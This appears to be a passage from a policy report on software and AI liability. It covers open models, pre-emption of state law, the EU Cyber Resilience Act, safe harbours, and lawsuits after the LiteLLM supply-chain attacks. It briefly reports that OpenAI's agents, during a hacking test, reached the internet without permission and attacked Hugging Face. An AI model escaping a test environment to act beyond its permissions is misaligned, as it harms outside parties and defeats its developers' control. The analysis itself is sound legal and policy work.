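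Liability is even harder to apply to openly released models. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of capable models. These developers may have no contract with their users and no record of who they are, and they cannot recall downloaded copies. Opponents fear that strict American rules would push customers towards such models, sending business abroad without removing the risk.

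Legislators can meet part of this objection by holding someone within their jurisdiction responsible. The EU's product directive makes the importer liable too if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a US representative to receive lawsuits. Its rule on deployers would also give American businesses a reason to test a downloaded Chinese model before building AI agents on it.

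New liability for developers would not deter a criminal who downloads a model and uses it to attack people. If capable open models become the main tool for hacking, liability for American developers will prevent a smaller share of the harm. This objection is much weaker for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which an American company was testing its own unreleased model.

### Proposals to override state liability law

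Most US negligence and product liability law is state law, so opponents have concentrated on pre-emption, Congress's power to override state law. In March the White House recommended that states not be allowed to regulate AI development and that one national standard replace "fifty discordant ones". Under its proposal, states could still enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers.

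Kraus points out that this phrase is ambiguous, because lawyers sometimes use it for laws that do not single out a particular activity. On that reading, an ordinary negligence claim would survive, but a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously might not, because it applies specifically to AI. According to Just Security, the main targets include state safety laws that create potential liability for catastrophic harm.

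Pre-emption of this kind would keep existing law and prevent states from filling its gaps. A single standard would spare developers from following many conflicting ones, which is a benefit for a product that people use in every state. But if Congress overrides state law without creating a federal duty, victims lose possible claims and get nothing in exchange.

Other proposals would pre-empt state laws in exchange for federal requirements on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Four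 months later Trahan released the CLAIM Act, which would hold developers strictly liable, so supporting pre-emption does not always mean opposing liability.

Senators were discussing a similar bargain in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

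The November midterm elections strengthened supporters of liability. Democrats won both chambers and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January, but a new federal liability law will probably still need Trump's agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

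## The case for security rules set in advance

A court usually looks at a firm's security only after someone has suffered a loss. A regulator can require a precaution beforehand, inspect for it, and fine a firm that lacks it, whether or not an attack happens. Fire codes work this way. Supporters of similar rules for software argue that such rules would influence firms with little to fear from a lawsuit.

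One such firm is the company in the worked example that could pay at most $30m in damages and so declined to spend $2m a year on a guarded release system. Suppose inspectors instead visited one company in ten each year and fined any that lacked the system $15m. Without the system, the company would expect to pay $1.5m a year in fines. Buying it would save the company those fines and $0.6m of its own losses, or $2.1m a year in total, so the company would buy it. The fine works because inspectors can detect a missing system in any year and the company can afford to pay.

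But the regulator has to know that the system is worth its price, and someone has to pay for the inspections.

### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. These factors favor different approaches for a compromised software package and for a test of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its time).

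Firms usually know their own risks better than a regulator does, which favours liability because it lets them choose their precautions. Their advantage is small for package compromises, because the precautions that would have stopped the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, such as cancelling exposed keys and keeping a build tool at a fixed version, are well known and much the same everywhere. Firms have a large advantage with AI tests, because the developer has the models, the logs and most of the people who understand them. However, each developer mainly knows about its own failures, and a regulator that received reports from all of them might notice a pattern sooner.

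In both cases, the inability to pay damages is a reason to set security rules in advance. Startups and volunteers could not cover their users' losses, and even the largest AI developer could not pay for a catastrophe.

Another reason to set rules in advance is that a firm at fault may escape a lawsuit. In the March attack, most of the supposed LiteLLM victims had probably lost their data through Trivy, so many lawsuits against BerriAI would have targeted the wrong company. Other victims lost only a few days of staff time, too little to justify a lawsuit. Victims of an AI agent may never learn which developer was running it. The public knows who attacked Hugging Face largely because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and announced it. An inspector avoids these problems because showing that a firm broke a security rule doesn't require proving who caused which loss.

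Liability costs less to run than rules set in advance. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, used the example of restaurants that need sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500, and a regulator that inspects every restaurant pays that for each one. A court has to check only after a fire, which happens at 1% of restaurants with sprinklers, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant.

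Random inspections reduce the gap. With a fine of $100,000, inspectors would need to visit only 2% of restaurants to make a $2,000 system worth buying, and the inspections would cost an average of $10 per restaurant. But lawsuits would have the same effect if they followed only half of all fires, and they would cost an average of $2.50 per restaurant. Lawsuits are still cheaper because sprinklers prevent most of the fires that would lead to them, while inspectors have to keep visiting restaurants that comply.

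Enforcing security rules for packages is a serious problem because no agency could inspect every new project on PyPI. Such rules therefore make most sense if they apply to commercial vendors and are easy to check. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a government could afford to station inspectors at each one. The main difficulty with requiring tests of those models is deciding what the tests should include.

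A rule for AI tests could require the developer to stop a hacking test and tell a regulator as soon as agents reach the internet without permission. Such a rule could be useful even if it didn't specify how to contain the agents. A team at OpenAI saw agents get this kind of unauthorized access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. He argued that regulators know too little about risk to control it by themselves, and that liability is too weak when firms cannot pay or may escape a lawsuit.

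### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone furthest in setting security rules for software. Its Cyber Resilience Act came into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. It covers most hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, including baby monitors.

Most of the duties fall on manufacturers. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The product can be free, and the manufacturer can be outside the EU. Volunteers who publish a package without trying to make money from it are not manufacturers. BerriAI is probably a manufacturer, at least for the version of LiteLLM it sells.

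Before releasing a product, a manufacturer must assess its security risks, design and produce it with those risks in mind, and make sure it has secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most manufacturers can certify their own compliance, but some products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment.

The manufacturer must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source packages. This might mean checking that a package still receives security updates and looking it up in a database of known flaws. A company that built LiteLLM into its own product would have to do these checks and could not simply blame BerriAI.

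This duty fits the March attack on LiteLLM itself less well. Trivy ran only on the server that built LiteLLM, so it never became a component of LiteLLM. To penalise BerriAI for failing to pin Trivy, a regulator would probably have to rely on the Act's broader requirement to produce software with a level of security appropriate to the risks.

After release, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. If it finds a flaw in someone else's component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. It must also keep a list of the product's components, but the list need only cover the product's direct dependencies. A firm whose product used LiteLLM through another package could leave it off the list, and might then take longer to discover that an attack on LiteLLM had affected the firm.

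The duty to report problems began on 11 September 2026. Until then, according to Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary efforts to share intelligence. Manufacturers must now report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives these deadlines:

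- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within one month for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability

The October attack on LiteLLM came less than six weeks after this duty began. An incident is severe under the Act if it could lead to malicious code running on users' systems, as the tampered release did. BerriAI learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October. If it was the manufacturer of the affected version, it had until about 13:00 UTC the next day to send an early warning.

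The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that support the development of open-source software for commercial use without being its manufacturer. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, who cannot fine them. They must also report problems, but only to the extent that they are involved in developing the software. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists stewards alongside manufacturers without giving them a separate start date. ENISA's web page *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes them as reporting "once applicable". The web page is closer to the text of the Act, whose article on stewards applies only from December 2027.

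The maximum fine for breaching the main security and reporting duties is €15m or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €100bn in turnover could therefore be fined up to €2.5bn. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. Some of the Act's articles apply early, but the article on fines does not, so the authorities probably cannot fine a manufacturer for a failure to report that happens before December 2027. Victims receive none of the money, although a breach of the Act can help a consumer prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

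The whole Act applies from 11 December 2027. Industry groups want more time because the technical standards that explain how to comply are late. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, urged lawmakers in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) to tie the Act's dates to the publication of those standards. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed giving the standards bodies two more months for work due that year. The proposal does not change the dates in the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). Under the Commission's timetable, some standards are still due only on 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers must comply.

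The Act would not have helped Hugging Face. It regulates products that companies supply on the EU market, and OpenAI was testing a research model it had no plans to release.

### Security attestations by US federal suppliers

The US has no equivalent law for software in general, but its government has tried to use its power as a customer. After the attack on SolarWinds, President Biden ordered federal agencies in May 2021 to demand better security from their suppliers. From 2024, a supplier's chief executive, or an employee authorized to sign for the company, had to attest that the company followed practices such as protecting the systems on which it built its software and tracking where the software's components came from.

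Nobody routinely checked whether the forms were true. In January 2025, days before he left office, Biden ordered suppliers to send supporting evidence as well. Trump cancelled that plan in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement for the forms themselves, arguing that the process had put compliance ahead of real security. Each agency can now decide whether to ask for the forms.

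Even without an inspector, a signed form gives the government grounds to sue if the statement is false. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly misled it. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8m, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws and misrepresented their security. But the act covers only the government's losses, so a private company harmed by the same flaws would recover nothing under it.

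### Outside checks on AI developers

California has chosen to rely on private experts to assess AI models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models. LaCasse gives a date of 1 January 2028, which is probably the deadline for designating them. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling audits covered by the law.

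Private organisations may find it easier than a state agency to hire specialists and change their methods. But if the law does not require an assessment, developers need another reason to get one. An early version of SB 813 would have provided one by giving developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. LaCasse mentions no such protection in the law that Newsom signed.

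Another California law, SB 53, shows how easily a rule written in advance can miss the next incident. Since January 2026, it has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face probably did not qualify on that ground.

At the federal level, outside checks depend on voluntary promises. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027,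 a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The accord sets no fine for a company that breaks its promise. A company that lied about its audits could face a claim for deceiving customers or investors, but one that admitted missing the deadline might face only embarrassment.

There is also good evidence that auditors are less honest when the companies they check choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with factories in Gujarat, India, that were required to have pollution audits. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories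 then polluted less. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wanted to please a client would have even more room to do so, because the safety of an AI test is harder to measure than pollution.

### How a safe harbour joins rules to liability

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it has met a stated standard. This gives the firm a reason to follow the standard even without inspections. Courts check compliance only after an attack, so the system keeps much of the saving in running costs that Shavell found in negligence law. A safe harbour also reduces the risk that a jury will use hindsight to hold a careful firm liable.

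Since 2018, an Ohio law has shielded businesses from liability for data breaches if they have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework (Choi 2025, *NIST's Software Un-Standards*). The best-known framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards but does not regulate companies.

Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, proposes a more demanding design for software vendors. Jim Dempsey, who teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that existing frameworks are too vague to decide who is liable. As Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, describes it, the proposal treats a flaw differently depending on how easily the vendor could have found it:

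- **Obvious flaws:** The law would set a minimum standard, or "floor", for the product itself. A vendor whose product fell below it would be liable however carefully the vendor had worked.
- **Flaws that a vendor might reasonably have found:** Courts would decide whether the product was defective, as they do with cars and other consumer goods.
- **Flaws that are very hard to find:** A vendor would be protected if it had followed a recognised process for developing secure software.

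Dempsey bases the minimum standard on the product itself because a vendor can follow every recommended practice and still ship a dangerous product. A product standard would not work for hidden flaws, since nobody can list them in advance, but a court can still check how carefully the vendor looked for them. According to Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter article on the proposal, a vendor would be liable only if someone exploited the flaw and caused damage.

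The floor is the hardest part to define. Dempsey's examples include default passwords and path traversal, a flaw that lets outsiders reach private files by altering a file's address. Jeff Williams, a security specialist who helped create a widely used list of common web flaws, objects that every type of vulnerability ranges "from completely obvious to insanely complex". This is a strong objection to including whole categories of coding mistake in the floor, but a weaker one to banning default passwords, because a vendor almost certainly knows when it has given every customer the same password.

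Dempsey's floor also suits ordinary bugs better than supply-chain attacks. The thieves who attacked LiteLLM added malicious code of their own rather than exploiting a mistake in its code. To cover such attacks, the floor would need rules about how vendors protect their releases. A proposal published by Lawfare comes closer, because it would make vendors automatically liable for a defined set of "worst practices" and immune if they followed the best ones. Leaving a key active for months after discovering that it had been public would be a good candidate for the worst practices.

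### Outdated checklists

Security advice can be wrong, and a rule can keep firms following it for years. In 2004 NIST published guidance that led many organisations to require staff to change their passwords every few months and include numbers and symbols. Staff made predictable changes, such as replacing a 1 with a 2, and in 2017 NIST advised against both requirements. If the original advice had been a condition of a safe harbour, firms would have had a legal reason to keep following it.

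NIST's history suggests that governments will struggle to keep detailed rules up to date. Choi found that NIST took an average of three years to write each of its early computing standards, or five if it worked with an industry group. The standards it issued between 1976 and 1986 still mostly followed priorities from 1969, and it has since withdrawn nearly all of those early standards. NIST now publishes voluntary frameworks that allow many ways of working. Choi concludes that there may be no single standard of reasonable care for software.

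The frameworks are flexible partly because they leave out the details. *Software Security Mapping Framework* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns 131 security requirements from several frameworks into more than 400 practical steps. A small vendor would need help to work through that many steps, and two honest auditors might disagree about which steps a requirement implied.

Rules can also conflict with each other as attacks change. The Record reports that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up, proposed a safe harbour for companies that patch known vulnerabilities. Fast patching is usually good advice, but in both attacks on LiteLLM the newest version contained the malware, and users who waited a few days before updating were safe.

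The Cyber Resilience Act deals with this problem by putting general duties in the law and leaving the details to technical standards, which are easier to change. Until those standards exist, it is unclear what the duties require in detail. Some precautions also go out of date slowly. Cancelling a stolen key was good practice twenty years ago and will probably remain so. A short list of such measures would have covered much of what went wrong at Aqua and BerriAI. Rules for AI tests will go out of date much faster, so lawmakers have more reason to give them an expiry date or to regulate mainly through duties to stop and report.

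### Careless firms that comply

A safe harbour removes the legal reason to take any precaution that is not on its list. Suppose the company in the worked example has bought the $2m release system, which reduces its yearly risk to 1%. Another measure would halve the remaining risk. It costs $0.5m a year and would prevent $1m of harm a year, so it is worth buying. If the release system alone qualifies the company for the safe harbour, the extra measure saves it only $0.1m a year of its own losses, so the company doesn't buy it. Without the safe harbour, a court could find the company negligent for lacking the measure. If the company had an even chance of having to pay, it would expect to lose another $0.9m a year in damages, so it would buy the measure.

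In September 2013 the American retailer Target received a certificate that it met the payment card industry's security standard. Two months later, hackers began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its checkouts. Target's security systems raised alarms, but its staff did not act on them in time. Under a safe harbour that required only the certificate, the victims would have had no claim against the company for that failure.

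Shavell's 2012 paper argues for this reason that compliance with regulation should not protect a firm from a negligence claim. A fire code may omit paper decorations close to hot lamps because writing and enforcing a rule for every hazard would cost too much, not because the regulator considered the danger and decided to allow it. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care but not as proof.

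Lawmakers can weaken a safe harbour and still keep some of its benefits. They could have courts presume that a firm was careful if it met the standard, but let claimants rebut this with evidence that the firm had ignored a known danger. Firms would lose some certainty, but mainly when they had been warned of a danger.

Rules set in advance could also require a firm to prove that it was following its security process at the time of the attack, not merely that it had one. An auditor might well have approved BerriAI's normal release process. But in the week of the October attack, the company had relaxed the approval rule, and the exposed master key still worked.

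## Which firm or person in the software chain should pay

NaTivia Esson worked as a contractor for Mercor, a San Francisco startup that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Between March 2025 and March 2026 she sent Mercor a tax form with her personal details each time she took on new work. On 31 March Mercor announced that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including recorded interviews and passports, and began to auction it. Esson sued Mercor on 1 April, according to ComplianceHub, a website for compliance staff.

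Esson had no say in whether Mercor used LiteLLM. Besides the thieves, four organisations played some part in her loss: Aqua, which made the scanner Trivy; BerriAI, which runs LiteLLM; the registry PyPI; and Mercor. Under current US law she has a realistic claim only against Mercor, even if one of the others was more careless.

### The attacker and the scanner's vendor

The thieves are plainly liable to Esson. She could bring several claims against them for hacking into Mercor's systems and selling her details, and the CFAA lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. But she would have to identify the thieves, bring them before a court and find assets to seize.

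Aqua is easy to find and has money. Esson could argue that Aqua carelessly left the intruder with some access when it replaced its credentials. Trivy's licence disclaims liability only to people who use the software, and Esson never did. But Aqua probably owed her no duty of care, because she had no contract with it and most of her losses are financial.

In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak from a gas storage facility near Los Angeles had driven thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses had lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses sue the gas company for purely financial losses, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could sue. The same problem arises with software, because one supplier's carelessness can affect even more people than a gas leak.

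Esson would also have to prove causation. If the thieves got Mercor's keys through LiteLLM, Aqua could blame BerriAI for installing Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. If Mercor ran Trivy on its own servers, the keys may have leaked days before the tampered LiteLLM release, in which case BerriAI would be the wrong defendant. The evidence is in Mercor's records, which Esson could not see before suing.

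BerriAI would face a different problem if it sued Aqua, because it used Trivy and so the licence applies to it. The licence, the standard Apache 2.0, excludes liability for negligence except where the law forbids this, and the licence's example of such an exception is "deliberate and grossly negligent acts". BerriAI would therefore need to show something much worse than an incomplete clean-up.

### LiteLLM's maker and the registry

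At least one group of contractors has sued BerriAI. Heidi White and Kristen Beltran filed an amended class action in a federal court in Texas on 5 April against Mercor, BerriAI and Delve, a company that had helped BerriAI obtain two well-known security certificates. The other defendants are ten unidentified AI companies that allegedly received contractors' data from Mercor.

White and Beltran allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports, writing the auditors' conclusions before customers had supplied any evidence, and that BerriAI displayed the resulting certificates to its users. Delve has denied similar accusations. Their claim is promising because courts often allow people to sue for financial loss when a defendant gave false information that others were meant to rely on. But White and Beltran trusted Mercor with their data, and there is little reason to think they saw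 LiteLLM's certificates. They may have to show that Mercor relied on the certificates and would have avoided LiteLLM without them. They would also have to show that an honest audit would have made a difference, and an auditor could easily have missed one build tool whose version wasn't fixed.

The plaintiffs also point out that BerriAI dropped Delve after the attack and announced that another company would help it get new certificates. They treat this as an implicit admission, but that argument is weak because a federal rule bars using later repairs as proof of negligence.

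A claim against PyPI would be even harder. The non-profit foundation that runs it had no dealings with Esson, may be immune under Section 230, and could argue that nobody expects a free registry to read every release. Its charitable status would not automatically protect it. A 1997 federal law shields volunteers at non-profits from many negligence claims, but not the non-profits themselves. ComplianceHub identifies four suits, none of which names PyPI or Aqua.

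### The firm that lost the data

Mercor has the clearest duty of any defendant to protect Esson's details because it collected them. Courts have become more willing to recognise this duty. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), a federal appeals court revived a negligence claim against an airport retailer after hackers stole the Social Security numbers of current and former staff, reasoning that the retailer could have foreseen such an attack.

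Lisa Gill, another contractor, filed her suit on the same day as Esson and wants to represent more than 40,000 people. She alleges that Mercor did not use multi-factor authentication, encrypt the data, limit access to it, monitor for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. She argues that stolen keys should not have given the thieves access to so much data. If she is right, she does not need to prove that Mercor should have spotted the malware in LiteLLM.

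Other contractors soon sued too. *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*, from SC Media, lists negligence, breach of an implied contract, unjust enrichment and invasion of privacy among the claims. The law firm Hausfeld filed another class action in California on 21 April, according to its *Mercor Data Breach*. By then contractors had brought at least seven, according to a Wall Street Journal count in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. In late April the suits were still at the first stage and the allegations were unproven. ComplianceHub expected the California cases to be combined and thought the Texas case might stay separate.

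### Stolen data that nobody has misused

Esson says she expects to spend considerable time and money protecting herself. To sue in federal court, she needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that only those whose files the agency had sent to other businesses could claim damages. The others had faced only a risk of harm that never came about, which did not entitle them to damages.

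Data theft is stronger evidence of harm than an error in a file nobody has opened. Inside Class Actions' *Federal court partially dismisses hacked hard drive claims* (2023) describes a California case in which hackers attacked old Western Digital hard drives. The owners could sue over their lost data but not over its possible future misuse, because they alleged only that the hackers had deleted it. Mercor's contractors, by contrast, can say that criminals took their data and offered it for sale.

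A claimant with standing to sue can still lose. In *Krottner v. Starbucks* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that employees had standing after someone stole a laptop containing their Social Security numbers. In a companion ruling, the same judges rejected the employees' negligence claims because the applicable state law did not allow compensation for a risk that had not yet caused harm.

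Even a successful class action may cost the defendant little. Settlements from 2018 to 2021 typically paid $1 to $5 per class member, according to a survey by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, cited by ComplianceHub. For 40,000 people that would be $40,000 to $200,000, although Mercor might pay more because the data was unusually sensitive. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, and losing a customer like that probably matters more than a typical settlement to a company that was reportedly heading for $1bn in annual revenue.

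A statute can change this by setting a fixed sum. California residents can claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, if thieves take certain unencrypted data because a business lacked reasonable security. If a quarter of Gill's proposed class lived in California, their claims could total $1m to $8m.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Mercor could try to recover its losses from BerriAI, just as BerriAI could try to recover from Aqua. But a company seeking to recover from its software supplier usually has to overcome the terms it accepted. The most closely watched recent example is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike.

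In July 2024 a defective update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed millions of Windows computers. The update reached customers through a supplier they trusted, as a tampered package would, although no attacker was involved. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike for about $500m. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike argued that its 2022 contract with Delta excluded indirect losses and capped its liability at a few million dollars. Even if the cap were $9m, Delta could recover less than 2% of its claim.

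Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Georgia law defines gross negligence as failing to take even the care that an inattentive person with common sense would take. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge's finding that this allegation and a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong" were enough to state a claim. At that stage she had to assume that Delta's allegations were true.

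The judge was much less sympathetic to Delta's attempt to avoid the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes her as writing that Delta and CrowdStrike were both sophisticated companies and could have agreed to avoid the rule.

The two headlines can both describe the same ruling, because most of Delta's claims survived but Delta lost arguments that could have taken its damages above the cap. Jones, a reporter for The Register, writes that CrowdStrike's lawyer still expects the cap to apply in the worst case. The lawyer may be wrong, because Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that excuses gross negligence. But Delta would first have to prove gross negligence, and the ruling did not lift the cap.

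The case suggests that a paying customer suing a software company needs to show that the company skipped an obvious, cheap precaution. BerriAI's failure to cancel the exposed key before the October attack comes close to meeting that standard. Its conduct before the March attack probably does not, because many careful companies also let their build servers install the newest version of a tool.

Two weeks before Ellerbe's ruling, a federal judge had allowed a class action by Delta's passengers against the airline to go ahead. Delta was therefore in much the same position as Mercor, because the people it dealt with could sue it and it might recover only a small part of its losses from the supplier that had made the mistake.

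### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to put the loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, which he called the cheapest cost avoider. The law's choice of party matters for software because thousands of companies cannot each negotiate with every maintainer whose code they install. If bargaining were free, they could move the loss to the right party by contract, whatever the law said.

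The choice often falls on the supplier because it may be able to secure a package for less than its users would together spend checking it. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) cites an industry estimate that an average Java application depends on 148 packages, which together change about 1,500 times a year, or roughly ten times per package. Suppose an engineer paid $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each change. A company would then spend about $250 a year checking one package, and 2,000 companies would spend $500,000 on the same checks. If the maintainer could secure its releases for $50,000 a year, it would spend a tenth as much as those companies.

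On this reasoning, Aqua was probably the cheapest cost avoider for the March attacks as a whole, because changing every credential would have stopped them at the start. BerriAI could have prevented its own part at almost no cost by pinning Trivy.

But neither company could have decided how much of Esson's data to keep, or which employees' keys would give access to it. Mercor could have prevented that part of the loss at the lowest cost. A registry might be able to scan for malware at the lowest cost, because it can scan a release once for everyone who might install it. Esson could have done very little except refuse the work.

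Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) by asking who was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. This test is hard to apply to software because the relevant knowledge is split between firms. BerriAI understands its release system but does not know which of its users keep passport scans, while Mercor knows what it stores but cannot inspect BerriAI's build server. If the law put the whole loss on either firm, the other would have less reason to be careful.

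A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), where a garbage truck without a reversing alarm had hit a man. Ford had made only the cab and chassis, and another company had turned them into a garbage truck. The court considered the custom of the trade, which company had more expertise, and at what stage it was practical to install an alarm, and held that Ford was not responsible for the missing alarm. Under the same factors, BerriAI would be responsible for how it publishes LiteLLM, and Mercor for what it lets LiteLLM access.

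### Choi's proposal for open-source code

Aqua and BerriAI are companies, but many of the packages they use come from volunteers. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks volunteers should sometimes be liable too. A 2024 review of the literature on software liability, which Choi cites, found no article that endorsed extending liability to open-source developers.

The article starts with the objection that volunteers give their code away. American courts once accepted a similar defence for charities. Massachusetts introduced it in 1876, and about 40 states had adopted it by 1938. Most have since abandoned it, in part because a good cause does not make an injury less serious and charities can buy insurance. Choi argues that since free hospital care lost this exemption, free code should not get it.

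Food donations are the closest comparison. When charities lost their immunity, legislators worried that shops would throw food away rather than risk a lawsuit. Every state passed a law to protect donors, and Congress added a federal one in 1996. The federal law still leaves donors liable for gross negligence and intentional misconduct. Similarly, nearly every state bars strict liability for infected blood, because for years no test could detect every infection, but patients can still sue for negligence.

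Choi's proposal has three parts:

- **Code donors:** Contributors would be liable for professional negligence, which means falling below the accepted practice of competent programmers, or only for gross negligence.
- **Code banks:** Sites that host code, such as GitHub, would have their own duty of care. It might include checking contributors' identities, reviewing code and scanning it for flaws.
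- **Research:** People could share code as research without liability, perhaps on separate sites that make clear it is not for commercial use.

Choi responds to the fear that liability would drive volunteers away by arguing that open source now suffers from too many poor projects rather than too few contributors, and that "a rising tide of liability risk could help lift coding standards". Choi concedes that many volunteers could never pay damages.

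The history of donated food gives this argument less support than it seems to. It shows that legislators will hold donors to some standard, but not that the standard makes donors careful. One study that Choi cites found no documented lawsuits against food donors before 2006, including the years before Congress acted. It also reports that Walmart had held back donations because it feared liability. So the fear of lawsuits may have reduced donations even without any documented suits.

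The history of the blood industry gives Choi stronger support, but mainly for the argument about hosting sites. Researchers developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma in the late 1960s, but the industry did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. Some scholars blame the delay on laws that protected the industry from strict liability. But patients sued blood banks, hospitals and manufacturers, and rarely the donors, who had little money.

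Choi also says there is substantial evidence that identifying contributors would deter attacks. The cited sources are mostly registries' announcements that they would require two-step logins, plus a post in which Google engineers argue that maintainers of critical software should not be anonymous. These sources show that large platforms think stronger identity checks are needed, but not that the checks would deter attackers. In both attacks on LiteLLM, the thieves used access stolen from real project members, so knowing the members' names would not have stopped them.

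Identity checks might have done more in the case of XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions, while other accounts, probably run by the same group, pressed him to hand over control. He did so in January 2023, and a year later Jia Tan hid a back door in an update. A law making maintainers pay for gross negligence would almost certainly not have applied to Collin, because an apparently reliable colleague had deceived him over two years. Under a stricter standard, he might have refused all help or given up the project.

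### Exempting volunteers and charging the firms that use their code

The more common view is that volunteers should be exempt and the companies that build on their work should be liable for it. The Biden administration took this position in 2023, and the EU exempts non-commercial open-source software from its product liability rules. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended making the "final goods assembler", the company that licenses the finished software to its users, liable for attacks that exploit known flaws it has not fixed.

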